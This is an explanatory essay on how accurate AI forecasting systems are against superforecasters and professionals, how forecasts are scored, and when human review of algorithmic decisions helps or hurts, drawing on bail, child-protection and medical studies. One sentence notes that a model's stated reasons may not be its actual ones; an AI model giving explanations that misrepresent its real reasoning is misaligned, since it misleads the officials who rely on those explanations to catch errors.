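Forethought thinks forecasting tools will do the most good if many people have them, because it is harder to exploit others' ignorance when everyone can see similar analysis. It also hopes the tools will help people notice gradual disempowerment in time to stop it. However, equal access to a forecast doesn't give people equal power to act on it. A tenant and a landlord may both learn that rents are about to rise, but only the landlord can set the rent. And when people use forecasts to compete with each other, giving everyone better ones may just mean that everyone has to do more to keep up. Narayanan and Kapoor already see this in legal services and scientific research, where competition can turn productivity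 gains into an arms race.

Véliz would put less effort into prediction. Penguin's *Prophecy* (2026) summarises her view as a call for better preparation instead. That is good advice for events nobody can forecast, but preparation often needs a forecast. For example, a town building a flood wall needs to estimate how high the water could rise to decide how high to build it.

Another remedy is to have public systems, or several competing ones. A public forecaster could serve people who can't pay, and competing hiring systems could give a rejected applicant a second chance. But systems with different owners may share foundations. Consult, which the British government built itself, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. *DSIT collaborates with Meta and Anthropic to modernise government services* (Dunton, 2026) reports that Meta is paying $1 million for a group of AI fellows to develop tools for the government.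 The tools will be open-source, which should make it easier for the government to maintain them without Meta. Still, five hiring systems built on one model could all reject the same applicant for the same bad reason. A strong public system also gives the state more power, which doesn't help if people are losing control to the state.

Agreed limits address competition more directly. If both insurers promised to keep human review, each would avoid a loss of 3 million, but either could gain 2 million by breaking the promise while the other kept it. If inspectors caught one cheat in four, the fine would have to be more than 8 million to make cheating unprofitable. Kulveit and colleagues support rules that require human oversight of critical decisions, but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and countries that refuse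 to adopt it may end up with the strongest economies.

The easiest way around a rule requiring human approval is to obey it only on paper. An insurer could keep one reviewer who approves every price within seconds, and its records would show that a person had signed off on each one. To detect this, an inspector would have to slip wrong prices into the queue and see whether the reviewer stopped them.

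## How accurate machine guidance is, and on which questions

A reviewer who approves everything does little harm if the machine is nearly always right. Its accuracy depends on the question. For decades, statistical rules have matched or beaten experts on narrow predictions, such as which firms will go bankrupt. Since 2024, researchers have also tested AI systems on open questions about politics, economics and technology, which are closer to what cabinets and boards want to know.

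### Scoring a forecast

One flood after a 12% forecast doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, so researchers score many forecasts together, usually with the Brier score. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability, *f*, and the outcome, *o*:

Brier score = average of (*f* − *o*)²

Suppose the river authority makes three forecasts:

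| Forecast of a flood | What happened | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | No flood | 0.0144 |
| 40% | No flood | 0.16 |
| 70% | Flood | 0.09 |

The average is 0.088. Zero would be perfect, and someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25.

Squaring the gaps gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If the true chance of a flood is 12%, a forecaster who says 12% can expect a score of about 0.106, while one who says 0% can expect 0.12, which is worse. If the authority used plain gaps instead, the forecaster who said 0% would do better, at 0.12 against 0.21, so the authority would be rewarding its forecaster for telling residents they were in no danger.

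Few people can tell whether 0.088 is a good score. In March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, adopted a friendlier scale, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Perfect foresight scores 100, answering 50% every time scores 50, and complete confidence in the wrong answer every time scores 0. The three flood forecasts score about 70, which isn't the percentage that were right, because the score also depends on confidence. A forecaster who gave 51% to everything that happened and 49% to everything that didn't would score only 51, despite favoring the right answer every time.

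The original post also wrongly stated that forecasters still get the best expected index by reporting what they believe. The index of a single forecast depends on the unsquared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so forecasters can improve their expected index by exaggerating. The Forecasting Research Institute published a correction after a reader pointed this out. The rankings don't change, because converting average Brier scores into the index preserves their order.

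A good average score can also hide what a steward most needs to know. Imagine 1,000 nights with two floods. One system forecasts a 0% chance of flooding every night and scores 95.5. Another forecasts 10% on 20 nights, including both flood nights, and 0% on the rest. It scores 95.8, only slightly better. But an authority that acts when the forecast chance is at least 5% would act before both floods with the second system and before neither with the first.

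### Superforecasters and AI systems on ForecastBench

Karger, Bastani and colleagues introduced ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute runs and regularly updates with new questions. The research group Epoch AI points out that a model can't have learned the answers in training, because the questions are about events that haven't happened yet.

Half of the questions in each round are "dataset questions", which software generates from templates using Wikipedia and public data on armed conflicts, the economy and share prices. One might be whether a company's share price will be higher in a month than it is today. The other half are "market questions", which come from betting and forecasting sites. One was whether Ukraine would hold a presidential election before a ceasefire with Russia.

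Harford reported these overall scores in October 2026:

| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 |
| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 |
| General AI models with no special tuning | Just over 61 |

The best AI systems were therefore about as accurate as the best people, and general models were slightly less accurate than the public. All four scores are closer to 50 than to 100, so even a system that matches a superforecaster still makes considerable errors.

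A specialised system usually consists of one or more general models with a research process built around them. The leading system in July came from a company called Cassi AI. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards what is irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability.

In March, the best AI systems were 2.7 points behind the superforecasters, and extending the earlier trend in a straight line suggested they would catch up in May 2027. In July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that they probably already had. AI systems had matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and Cassi's system then ranked above them on market questions. The institute considers market questions a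 better test of human-like skill because they often concern one-off events.

"Parity" here means the institute couldn't detect a difference. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. These results are consistent with equal accuracy, but also with a small advantage for the superforecasters.

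### Professionals and bots on Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus compares people with AI systems, which it calls bots, on the same questions at the same time. In spring 2026, it gave 99 questions to ten professional forecasters and to the bots. The questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public by mid-March. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them, then combined each side's forecasts into a team forecast.

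The professionals finished ahead by 1.25 points per question on Metaculus's scale, where zero means a tie. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots, so the result doesn't show which group was better at forecasting. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. They had the better score on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins.

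*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an even closer result, with the professionals winning by 0.26 points, a gap too small to mean anything. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

These results also suggest that an institution combining AI forecasts won't benefit from adding more systems if most of them are weak. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points and did much worse than a team of the ten best bots.

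AI systems did better in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to the public. The summer Cup had hundreds of entrants, and AI systems came first, second and fifth. According to the Hindustan Times, Jeffrey Liang, a Texan working alone, built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat systems from four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. A town or a charity might therefore be able to afford a good forecasting system of its own.

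However, the people who enter the Cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its scoring rewards staying close to the right answer for longer, which suits a system that can recheck the news all day. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) compares Cup results to exhibition matches. De Neufville is a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, and a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

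He changed his mind partly because he came to think hard-to-explain judgement matters less in forecasting than he had believed. People often rely on it because proper research would take too long. Preseen's system can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question it read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters to track the Pope's travels.

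### A human baseline from 2024

The people and the machines on ForecastBench answered different questions. The 39 superforecasters made their forecasts on a single day in July 2024, while AI systems are answering new questions in 2026. Harford notes that some questions are much easier than others. It is easier, for example, to say whether Scotland will declare independence this month than whether Vladimir Putin will still be Russia's president in four years. The institute adjusts scores for difficulty but says the comparison becomes less reliable over time.

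Testing today's models on the 2024 questions wouldn't fix this, because they may already have information about the outcomes. Developers can restrict a model to older information, but the answers sometimes get through anyway. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, therefore treats claims of parity as unreliable when they rest on questions whose answers were already known.

The best solution is to have superforecasters answer new questions alongside the machines. The institute promised a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Harford wrote in October that it was still gathering them, and no results seem to have appeared by early December.

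Good Judgment, a leading critic of the comparison, sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but its objections are still worth considering. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that many of the questions concern data-rich subjects that suit machines, and that with so many AI entries, one may eventually pass the human score by luck. The company's chief executive, Warren Hatch, thinks people will keep an advantage where data are sparse and conditions are changing, because "machines are backward looking by definition."

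Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported in April that superforecasters led the best AI on market questions, 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. The superforecasters' forecasts and difficulty-adjusted Brier score had not changed. Their index score fell because the pool of market questions had become harder on average, and the institute adds the average difficulty of the whole pool to the difficulty-adjusted score before converting it to the index. Index scores from different dates are therefore not comparable.

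A reader of Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* raised an objection in AI's favor, noting that the human score is the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member. An AI that matches that median may be better than most individual superforecasters. This matters to an institution that would otherwise rely on one expert rather than thirty-nine.

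### Whether the forecasters beat the market price

ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price with each market question. That price implies a probability, so an entry can get a respectable score by copying it.

In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026) examined more than 423,000 forecasts to see which forecasters had added anything to the market price. Copying that price would have earned an index of about 70.9 on the market questions. The institute's own test models averaged 68.1 when they could see the price, so they would have scored higher by copying it. Without the price they scored 51.5, barely better than answering 50% every time. Those models lacked the research tools of specialised systems, so their results are weak evidence about Cassi.

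Of 527 entries with enough scored questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and Dominus concluded that none had demonstrably beaten the price it was shown. Two entries, Cassi's system and the superforecasters, looked like they beat the market. But about 90 entries could plausibly have been no better or worse than the market, and chance alone would make about two of those look like winners.

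Both had already been at the centre of the public argument, so their scores weren't why Dominus picked them out. Each one's lead over the market, considered separately, would be unlikely to arise by chance. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083 on their market questions, against 0.100 for the market.

The test was also harder than beating "the price it was shown." Dominus measured the leads against the price on the day forecasts were due, while the price in the question was ten days older and somewhat less accurate. An entry could therefore have improved on the price it saw and still failed the test. But many entries probably did add nothing, since three-quarters of those on the public leaderboard scored no better than copying the older price would have.

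Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, reached a similar conclusion about general models over 25 rounds of ForecastBench. The superforecasters in the only round with human forecasts added at least ten times as much information as the models did.

Profits are another kind of evidence, because nobody can expect to make money by agreeing with the market. The Hindustan Times reported in September that the company FutureSearch had gained 6% since June on the $100,000 its system was betting. According to Astral Codex Ten, the company also claims to be beating the stock market. Companies that lose money are less likely to mention it, so FutureSearch may be unusual.

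A minister who wants to know who will win an election can look up a market price for free. She has more use for an AI forecaster on questions that no market covers, such as how many people will apply for a new benefit. A score that depends partly on the AI having a market price to start from is weak evidence of how well it would forecast those questions. The Metaculus comparison is somewhat better evidence, because the bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

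### What would happen if we acted

Stewards usually need conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if they do something. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Scott Alexander later discussed the problem with researchers at the institute. He reports in Astral Codex Ten that the researchers expected gradual improvement but still thought the systems were worse than top superforecasters. The institute is preparing a better test.

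A system that does well on ordinary questions may not do well on conditional ones. It can often answer an ordinary question by finding out how often similar things have happened and adjusting for the latest news. To answer a conditional question, it has to imagine a world that may never exist. It also has less to learn from, because nobody can score a forecast about an option that a government didn't take.

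As Alexander's example of the socialist candidate showed, even an accurate conditional forecast can give bad advice. To see this in numbers, suppose researchers have records of 1,000 storms. In each cell, the table shows the number of storms in which people died:

| | Town evacuated | Town stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Severe storms | 40 of 400 (10%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Milder storms | 1 of 100 (1%) | 8 of 400 (2%) |
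| All storms | 41 of 500 (8.2%) | 28 of 500 (5.6%) |

Evacuating halves the chance of deaths, assuming storms of the same severity are otherwise alike. But towns evacuate mostly before severe storms, so deaths are more common overall in towns that evacuated. A system given only the bottom row would predict that deaths are more likely if the town evacuates. That conditional forecast is accurate, but a mayor who took it as a reason to stay would put people in danger. She needs a causal forecast, which estimates the difference her decision would make.

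A system can make a causal forecast by combining many conditional ones. For example, it can compare evacuating with staying in a severe storm and then in milder ones, and add other facts, such as whether the evacuation would happen at night. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 combinations, which would be too much work for a human team but might need only a little more computing from an AI company. At least one company already tries something like this, though Alexander knew of no study of how well it works. The method can still fail if the system leaves out a fact that matters.

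### Testing causal forecasts in a strategy game

Researchers can rerun a game with one decision changed, which nobody can do with a real election or storm. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a game in which players build civilisations, trade and fight wars. The forecaster reads a report on the current state of the game and answers questions about its future. The game then continues, and the researchers score the answers.

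Researchers can test a causal forecast by changing one thing in a saved game and running both versions. Suppose two rival civilisations go to war in 90 of 200 runs without a treaty, and in 60 of 200 runs that start the same except for a treaty. The treaty has reduced the chance of war from 45% to 30%, so a forecaster who said it would make no difference was wrong by 15 percentage points. Researchers can also produce many examples of rare disasters, which might take centuries to collect in the real world.

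A game is much simpler than a country, so a system's score in Freeciv is unlikely to match its score on foreign policy. The hope is that the drop in score from ordinary to causal questions is similar in both. If a system does well on ordinary questions in the game but badly on causal ones, a government would have good reason to doubt its policy advice. A good result on causal questions would be less informative, because real societies, unlike the game, keep changing their rules.

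### Distant and unprecedented events

Most tests cover weeks or months, because neither researchers nor people who bet want to wait decades for results. The Hindustan Times article cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Skilled forecasters can therefore see further ahead, but even the best become less accurate as the distance grows. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks that people still have the advantage over periods of years, though AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

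Accuracy on short-term questions may not show whose long-term forecasts to believe. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and subject experts about risks to humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics and AI. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. That result gives no reason to prefer either group's forecasts where they disagree about 2100.

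Some things may be impossible to forecast however good the forecaster is. Weather forecasts become little better than chance about 15 days ahead, because tiny differences in the atmosphere grow quickly. Nobody knows where the limit lies for politics. If accuracy levels off even as forecasting systems improve, that might show where it is.

Unprecedented events are hard to forecast for a different reason, which is that there is no record of similar events to start from. The clearest example is AI progress, which both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, famous mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes, by the end of the year. OpenAI published a solution to one in September. Forecasters also underestimated how quickly AI would improve at forecasting. In a survey published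 in February, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. AI matched the superforecasters' score five months after the survey.

Some experts told Alexander that this may be less damning than it looks. Events that a forecaster gives a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, and surprises about AI tend to happen together. The chance of three such surprises all happening would be one in 8,000 if they were independent, but it could be as high as one in 20 if they all depended on a single question, such as whether larger models would keep improving. A forecaster could get dozens of forecasts wrong through a single mistake about that question.

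A more worrying explanation is that the usual forecasting method fails for AI. Good forecasters normally start from the past rate of change and adjust a little. That works for most subjects, but it would mislead them about a technology whose progress is speeding up. Telling an AI forecaster to assume rapid progress isn't enough to fix this. According to the institute's researchers, it then raises its estimates for every question about AI without estimating how rapid progress would affect each one. A government that relies on forecasts that underestimate AI progress may prepare too late.

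### Diagnosis as a contrast

Machines have a much clearer lead in some kinds of medical diagnosis. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study the company published in *Science* in October. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

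These leads are far larger than any AI systems have achieved against superforecasters. One reason is that the patient already has the disease before diagnosis begins, so enough questions and tests can usually identify it, whereas research can't establish who will win an election that voters haven't decided. Medicine also has a vast written record of earlier patients and what turned out to be wrong with them.

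The people in the comparison also differed, since generalist physicians facing cases that would puzzle specialists are more like ForecastBench's ordinary people than its superforecasters. The simulated cases tested only diagnosis, which is one part of a doctor's decision. After a correct diagnosis of cancer, a frail patient of 90 and their doctor still have to decide whether surgery is worthwhile.

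### Trusting a system on its record

A good record can be enough when the same kind of question comes up often and the answer is known soon after, as with flood barriers in ordinary storms. But developers keep changing their systems, as Cassi did between January and July, so part of the record may come from an earlier version.

Records are much less informative about rare disasters. Suppose a system gives a dam a 1% chance of failing each year, and the true figure is 3%. The dam still has a 54% chance of surviving the next 20 years, and if it does, the system will appear to have been right. A company with thousands of similar dams could detect the error much sooner from their combined record.

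When a model has little track record on a question, the reasons it gives can help officials find errors in its forecast. An official can check whether a cited law exists, or notice that the model has missed a strike at the port. But a model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones, so a convincing explanation is not evidence that the forecast is right.

Stewards can also build a record where none exists by asking for forecasts that can be checked sooner. If a system gives a new rail line a 70% chance of paying for itself by 2045, the transport ministry can also ask it to forecast the number of passengers in the first year, the cost of the tunnels and the date the first train will run. Accurate forecasts of these won't prove the 2045 forecast right, but inaccurate ones would give the ministry a reason to reconsider while it could still change the plan.

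## Whether human review makes the decisions better

Even very accurate machines make mistakes, so institutions usually have a person check their output. Whether this helps depends on which answers the person changes. Suppose a machine answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right, and a reviewer overrides 100 of its answers. If 60 of those answers were right, the overrides lose 60 correct answers and gain 40, so accuracy falls from 90% to 88%.

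This reviewer has some skill. Someone who overrode 100 answers at random would catch about 10 of the machine's 100 mistakes, and this reviewer caught 40 but still made the results worse. To improve them, a reviewer has to pick out cases in which the machine is more often wrong than right, which is hard when it is right nine times out of ten overall.

Grove and Meehl's arithmetic about experts who depart from a formula leads to the same rule. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) considers cases where the machine is more accurate than the reviewer, and the reviewer leaves its answer alone whenever they agree. It proves that the pair then does better than either alone exactly when the overrides satisfy this rule.

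The condition becomes harder to meet as the machine improves. Suppose a reviewer catches 40% of a machine's errors and wrongly rejects 5% of its correct answers. Over 1,000 cases, the results would be:

| Machine's accuracy | Errors corrected | Correct answers lost | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 40 | 84% |
| 90% | 40 | 45 | 89.5% |
| 96% | 16 | 48 | 92.8% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. An agency that upgrades its system and keeps the same review process could turn a useful check into a harmful one without noticing, because its final results would still improve.

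Questions with more than two possible answers are harder still, since a reviewer can replace one wrong answer with another. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports on clinicians who diagnosed ear images, saw an AI tool's advice and then gave a final answer. They rejected the tool's advice in 104 cases and were right in 33 of them. Professors were right in 11 of 26, senior residents in 14 of 30 and junior residents in 8 of 48. The tool may also have been wrong in some of the other 71 cases, but the rejections improved on its answers only if it was right in fewer than 33 of those. The clinicians still gained a lot from the tool. After seeing its advice, they corrected 384 of their own mistakes and abandoned only 46 correct diagnoses.

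### Doing better than the person, and better than both

The ear study shows that whether working together helps depends on what it is compared with. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together.

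The experiments used different scores, so the researchers converted the results into 370 effect sizes. They used a measure called Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

*g* = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

The standard deviation describes how widely scores vary. If it is 10 percentage points, a *g* of 0.5 means that the combination scored 5 points higher. The averages were:

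| Comparison | *g* |
|---|---|
| Combination against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better | −0.54 |

Adding AI usually helped the person, but adding a person usually worsened the results of an AI system that was already better than the person. One set of experiments in the analysis shows both patterns. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%.

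An institution should choose the comparison that matches its options. If the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, the hospital needs to know whether adding the tool improves on the doctor alone. If the hospital could let the tool decide, it also needs to know whether adding the doctor improves on the tool alone. It has to work out whether the doctor or the tool is better before it sets up the process, whereas the researchers could look at the results first.

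Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. Another reason may be that a better machine leaves fewer errors to find, as in the table of reviewers above. Campagner and colleagues' data from seven clinical studies fit the same pattern. The combination outperformed both the clinicians and the AI only in the three studies where the clinicians were more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate.

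In one of those four, radiologists read knee scans and then saw advice from a simulated AI system. They kept their own reading against its advice 440 times and were right in 202 of those cases, or 46%. Their final accuracy was 77%, against 80% for the system. By contrast, doctors who examined videos of bowel lesions disagreed with a real AI tool and kept their own view 1,205 times, and were right 954 times. Their final accuracy was 80%, against 73% for the tool and 77% for the doctors unaided.

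### Newer AI and the chance to learn

The experiments in the 2024 analysis are now old, and few involved AI that writes text or holds a conversation. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, examined generative AI using an almost entirely different set of studies. By October 2026 they had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, because most studies didn't test the AI alone. It shrinks to −0.20 without the most unusual experiments.

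For the update, AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. They call this a sanity check and say larger independent audits are still necessary. The update includes only peer-reviewed work, so many of the AI systems it covers are probably older than those now in use.

People might do better if they had a chance to learn where the machine fails. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that a typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions that told people the correct answer after each case.

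That feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, combinations did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, with a *g* of −0.31. With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was +0.30. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, but someone who sees the outcomes can learn which explanations to distrust.

This idea is promising, but the evidence for it is thin. The +0.30 estimate comes from 24 effect sizes, and its uncertainty range runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Some decisions, such as jailing a defendant before trial, never produce this kind of feedback.

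### How judges use risk scores

Courts are a good source of evidence from outside the laboratory, because many American judges receive a risk score and remain free to ignore it. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research and conclude that these scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. Judges often override them, and the researchers found no sign that judges rely on them too much.

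How often judges agree with an AI recommendation is a poor measure of how much it influences them. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomized whether the judge in each bail case saw a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the person on a signature. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the cases in which the judge saw it and 69.9% of the cases in which the judge did not, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway.

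Seeing the recommendation didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following it automatically would have made them worse, mainly because it called for cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. In the bail study, by contrast, a machine-learning model looked much better than the judges, possibly because the Dane County tool was much simpler. It used nine factors about criminal history, along with age, and a fixed formula turned its scores into a recommendation. The laboratory experiments found gains from working together when the human was more accurate than the machine, as the judge was here, but the trial found none.

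Algorithmic recommendations can still change decisions in borderline cases. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 40% in borderline cases.

Judges depart from a tool's score more often for some kinds of defendants than for others. In Virginia, a defendant's age, marital status, job and race all predicted whether the judge would follow the sentencing tool. Departures related to race meant longer sentences for Black defendants, while those related to the other factors went with more lenient sentences. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a similar problem in Kentucky, where judges were more likely to ignore advice to be lenient when the defendant was Black than when a similar defendant was white.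 The tool, part of a bail reform, increased racial disparities in release. A tool can therefore treat two groups alike and still lead to unequal decisions if people override it more often for one group.

### The judges who beat the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence on which overrides improve decisions. It covers 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large American city. The judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of its recommendations to detain one, or 18% overall.

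A judge may override an algorithm because she is more lenient than its designers, which doesn't mean she is worse at judging risk. The researchers separated leniency from skill by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared her results with those from releasing the 80% the algorithm rated safest. As in the bail study, they had to estimate the missing outcomes for jailed defendants.

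On this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, human discretion raised the rate at which released defendants missed court or faced a new arrest by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Their success seems to come from how they used facts the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the less successful judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they were more likely to jail the next low-risk defendants, with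 no detectable reduction in misconduct.

The researchers could estimate the share of good judges more reliably than they could tell which judges were good, because the results for each individual were too uncertain. That makes it hard to let only the best judges override the algorithm. The problem would be worse for a river authority whose officer overrides the system ten times in a year. An officer who is right in only 40% of overrides over the long run still has about a one-in-six chance of being right in at least six of those ten, so the authority could give more freedom to someone who was just lucky. It would be safer to teach every officer what the successful judges seem to do, which is to look for relevant facts that the system lacks and ignore dramatic events that have no bearing on the case.

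### A trial in child protection

The Dane County trial evaluated a single judge. A trial with about 170 workers at an American child protection agency had a more encouraging result. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied teams that decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A team usually has about five people and must decide within minutes. The agency can't visit every family.

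In a randomly chosen part of the 4,681 cases, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20. The score predicted, based on past records, whether the agency would remove the child from home within two years. Teams consulted it in at least 73% of those cases and were free to ignore it. The researchers linked the cases to hospital records to measure harm to children without relying on the agency's judgement.

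Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The agency didn't carry out more investigations overall, so the gain seems to have come from better choices about which children to investigate. The teams didn't simply investigate the highest-scoring children. Their notes suggest that the score saved them from searching through a family's history and left more time to discuss what had changed since.

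This may be why the combination worked. The score summarised the past, while the workers also had the new report. They could also consider whether a visit would help, which the score didn't predict. For example, another visit might add little for a high-risk child whose family the agency already visits every week.

Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This estimate is less certain than the fall in injuries, because legal and practical constraints ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided by itself, so they had to infer from the data how such a group might have done.

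Some evidence from medicine suggests that the surrounding process matters. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review of trials and other studies, found that decision tools had clearer benefits when hospitals built them into the way staff worked than when the tools only sent alerts. In one study of 6,848 pneumonia patients, a built-in tool was associated with 38% lower odds of dying within 30 days. These results show that a tool can help staff, but they don't show that staff made better decisions than the tool would have made alone.

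### Three ways to combine people and machines

Having a person approve everything is only one way to combine human and machine judgement. An institution can also average their judgements, or send people only the cases in which the machine's confidence is low.

Averaging works because errors partly cancel. If the flood system predicts that the river will reach 3.2 metres, the officer predicts 2.6 and it reaches 3.0, the average of 2.9 is closer than either. Suppose both have the same average squared error, *σ*², and neither tends to guess too high or too low. If *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the average squared error of the combined forecast is

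*σ*²(1 + *ρ*)/2

Averaging two equally accurate estimates halves the expected squared error if their errors are unrelated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both estimates rely on the same gauges, averaging reduces it by only 10%.

Combining the system's estimate with a weaker forecaster's can still reduce error. Suppose the officer's squared error is 4 and the system's is 1, and their errors are unrelated. Weighting the two estimates equally gives a squared error of 1.25, which is worse than using the system alone, but giving the system 80% of the weight and the officer 20% lowers it to 0.8. This doesn't require anyone to work out on which nights the system is wrong. However, the officer has to write down an estimate before seeing the system's, or the errors will no longer be independent.

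Berger and colleagues say that the gains from combining independent judgements statistically are well documented. The method works less well for yes-or-no answers. When a person and a machine disagree, there is no halfway point between "guilty" and "innocent", and always siding with the more accurate one gives the same accuracy as using that one alone. Averaging therefore needs probabilities, or at least some measure of each side's confidence.

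Researchers call the practice of sending uncertain cases to people "deferral". *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) distinguishes it from methods that merge both judgements into one answer, because under deferral either the person or the machine decides each case. Suppose a machine assigns high confidence to 800 of 1,000 cases and gets 784 of them right. It gets only 116 of the other 200 right, for a total of 900. If people take over those 200 and get 150 right, the total rises to 934, with people reviewing only a fifth of the cases. But if the cases are hard for people too and they get only 110 right, the total falls to 894. Deferral improves the total if people are better than the machine on the cases they receive, even if they are worse overall.

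There is much less evidence for deferral in practice. Campagner and colleagues describe the literature as mostly theoretical. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* tests a related idea, in which a second model hides advice that is likely to be wrong, but the clinicians' responses were simulated. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, and their small average gain could easily have been due to chance. The 2026 update links dividing the work to better results, but presents this as a hypothesis to test.

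| Design | What it needs | Evidence | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging independent estimates | Numerical estimates made separately, and sensible weights | Good for forecasts and other graded judgements | Both sides make the same mistakes |
| Sending uncertain cases to people | Reliable signs of when the machine may be wrong, and people who do better on those cases | Mostly theory and simulation | The machine is confident and wrong |
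| Human approval of everything | Reviewers whose overrides are right more often than wrong | Plenty, with losses on average where the machine is better | Reviewers lack information, time or skill |

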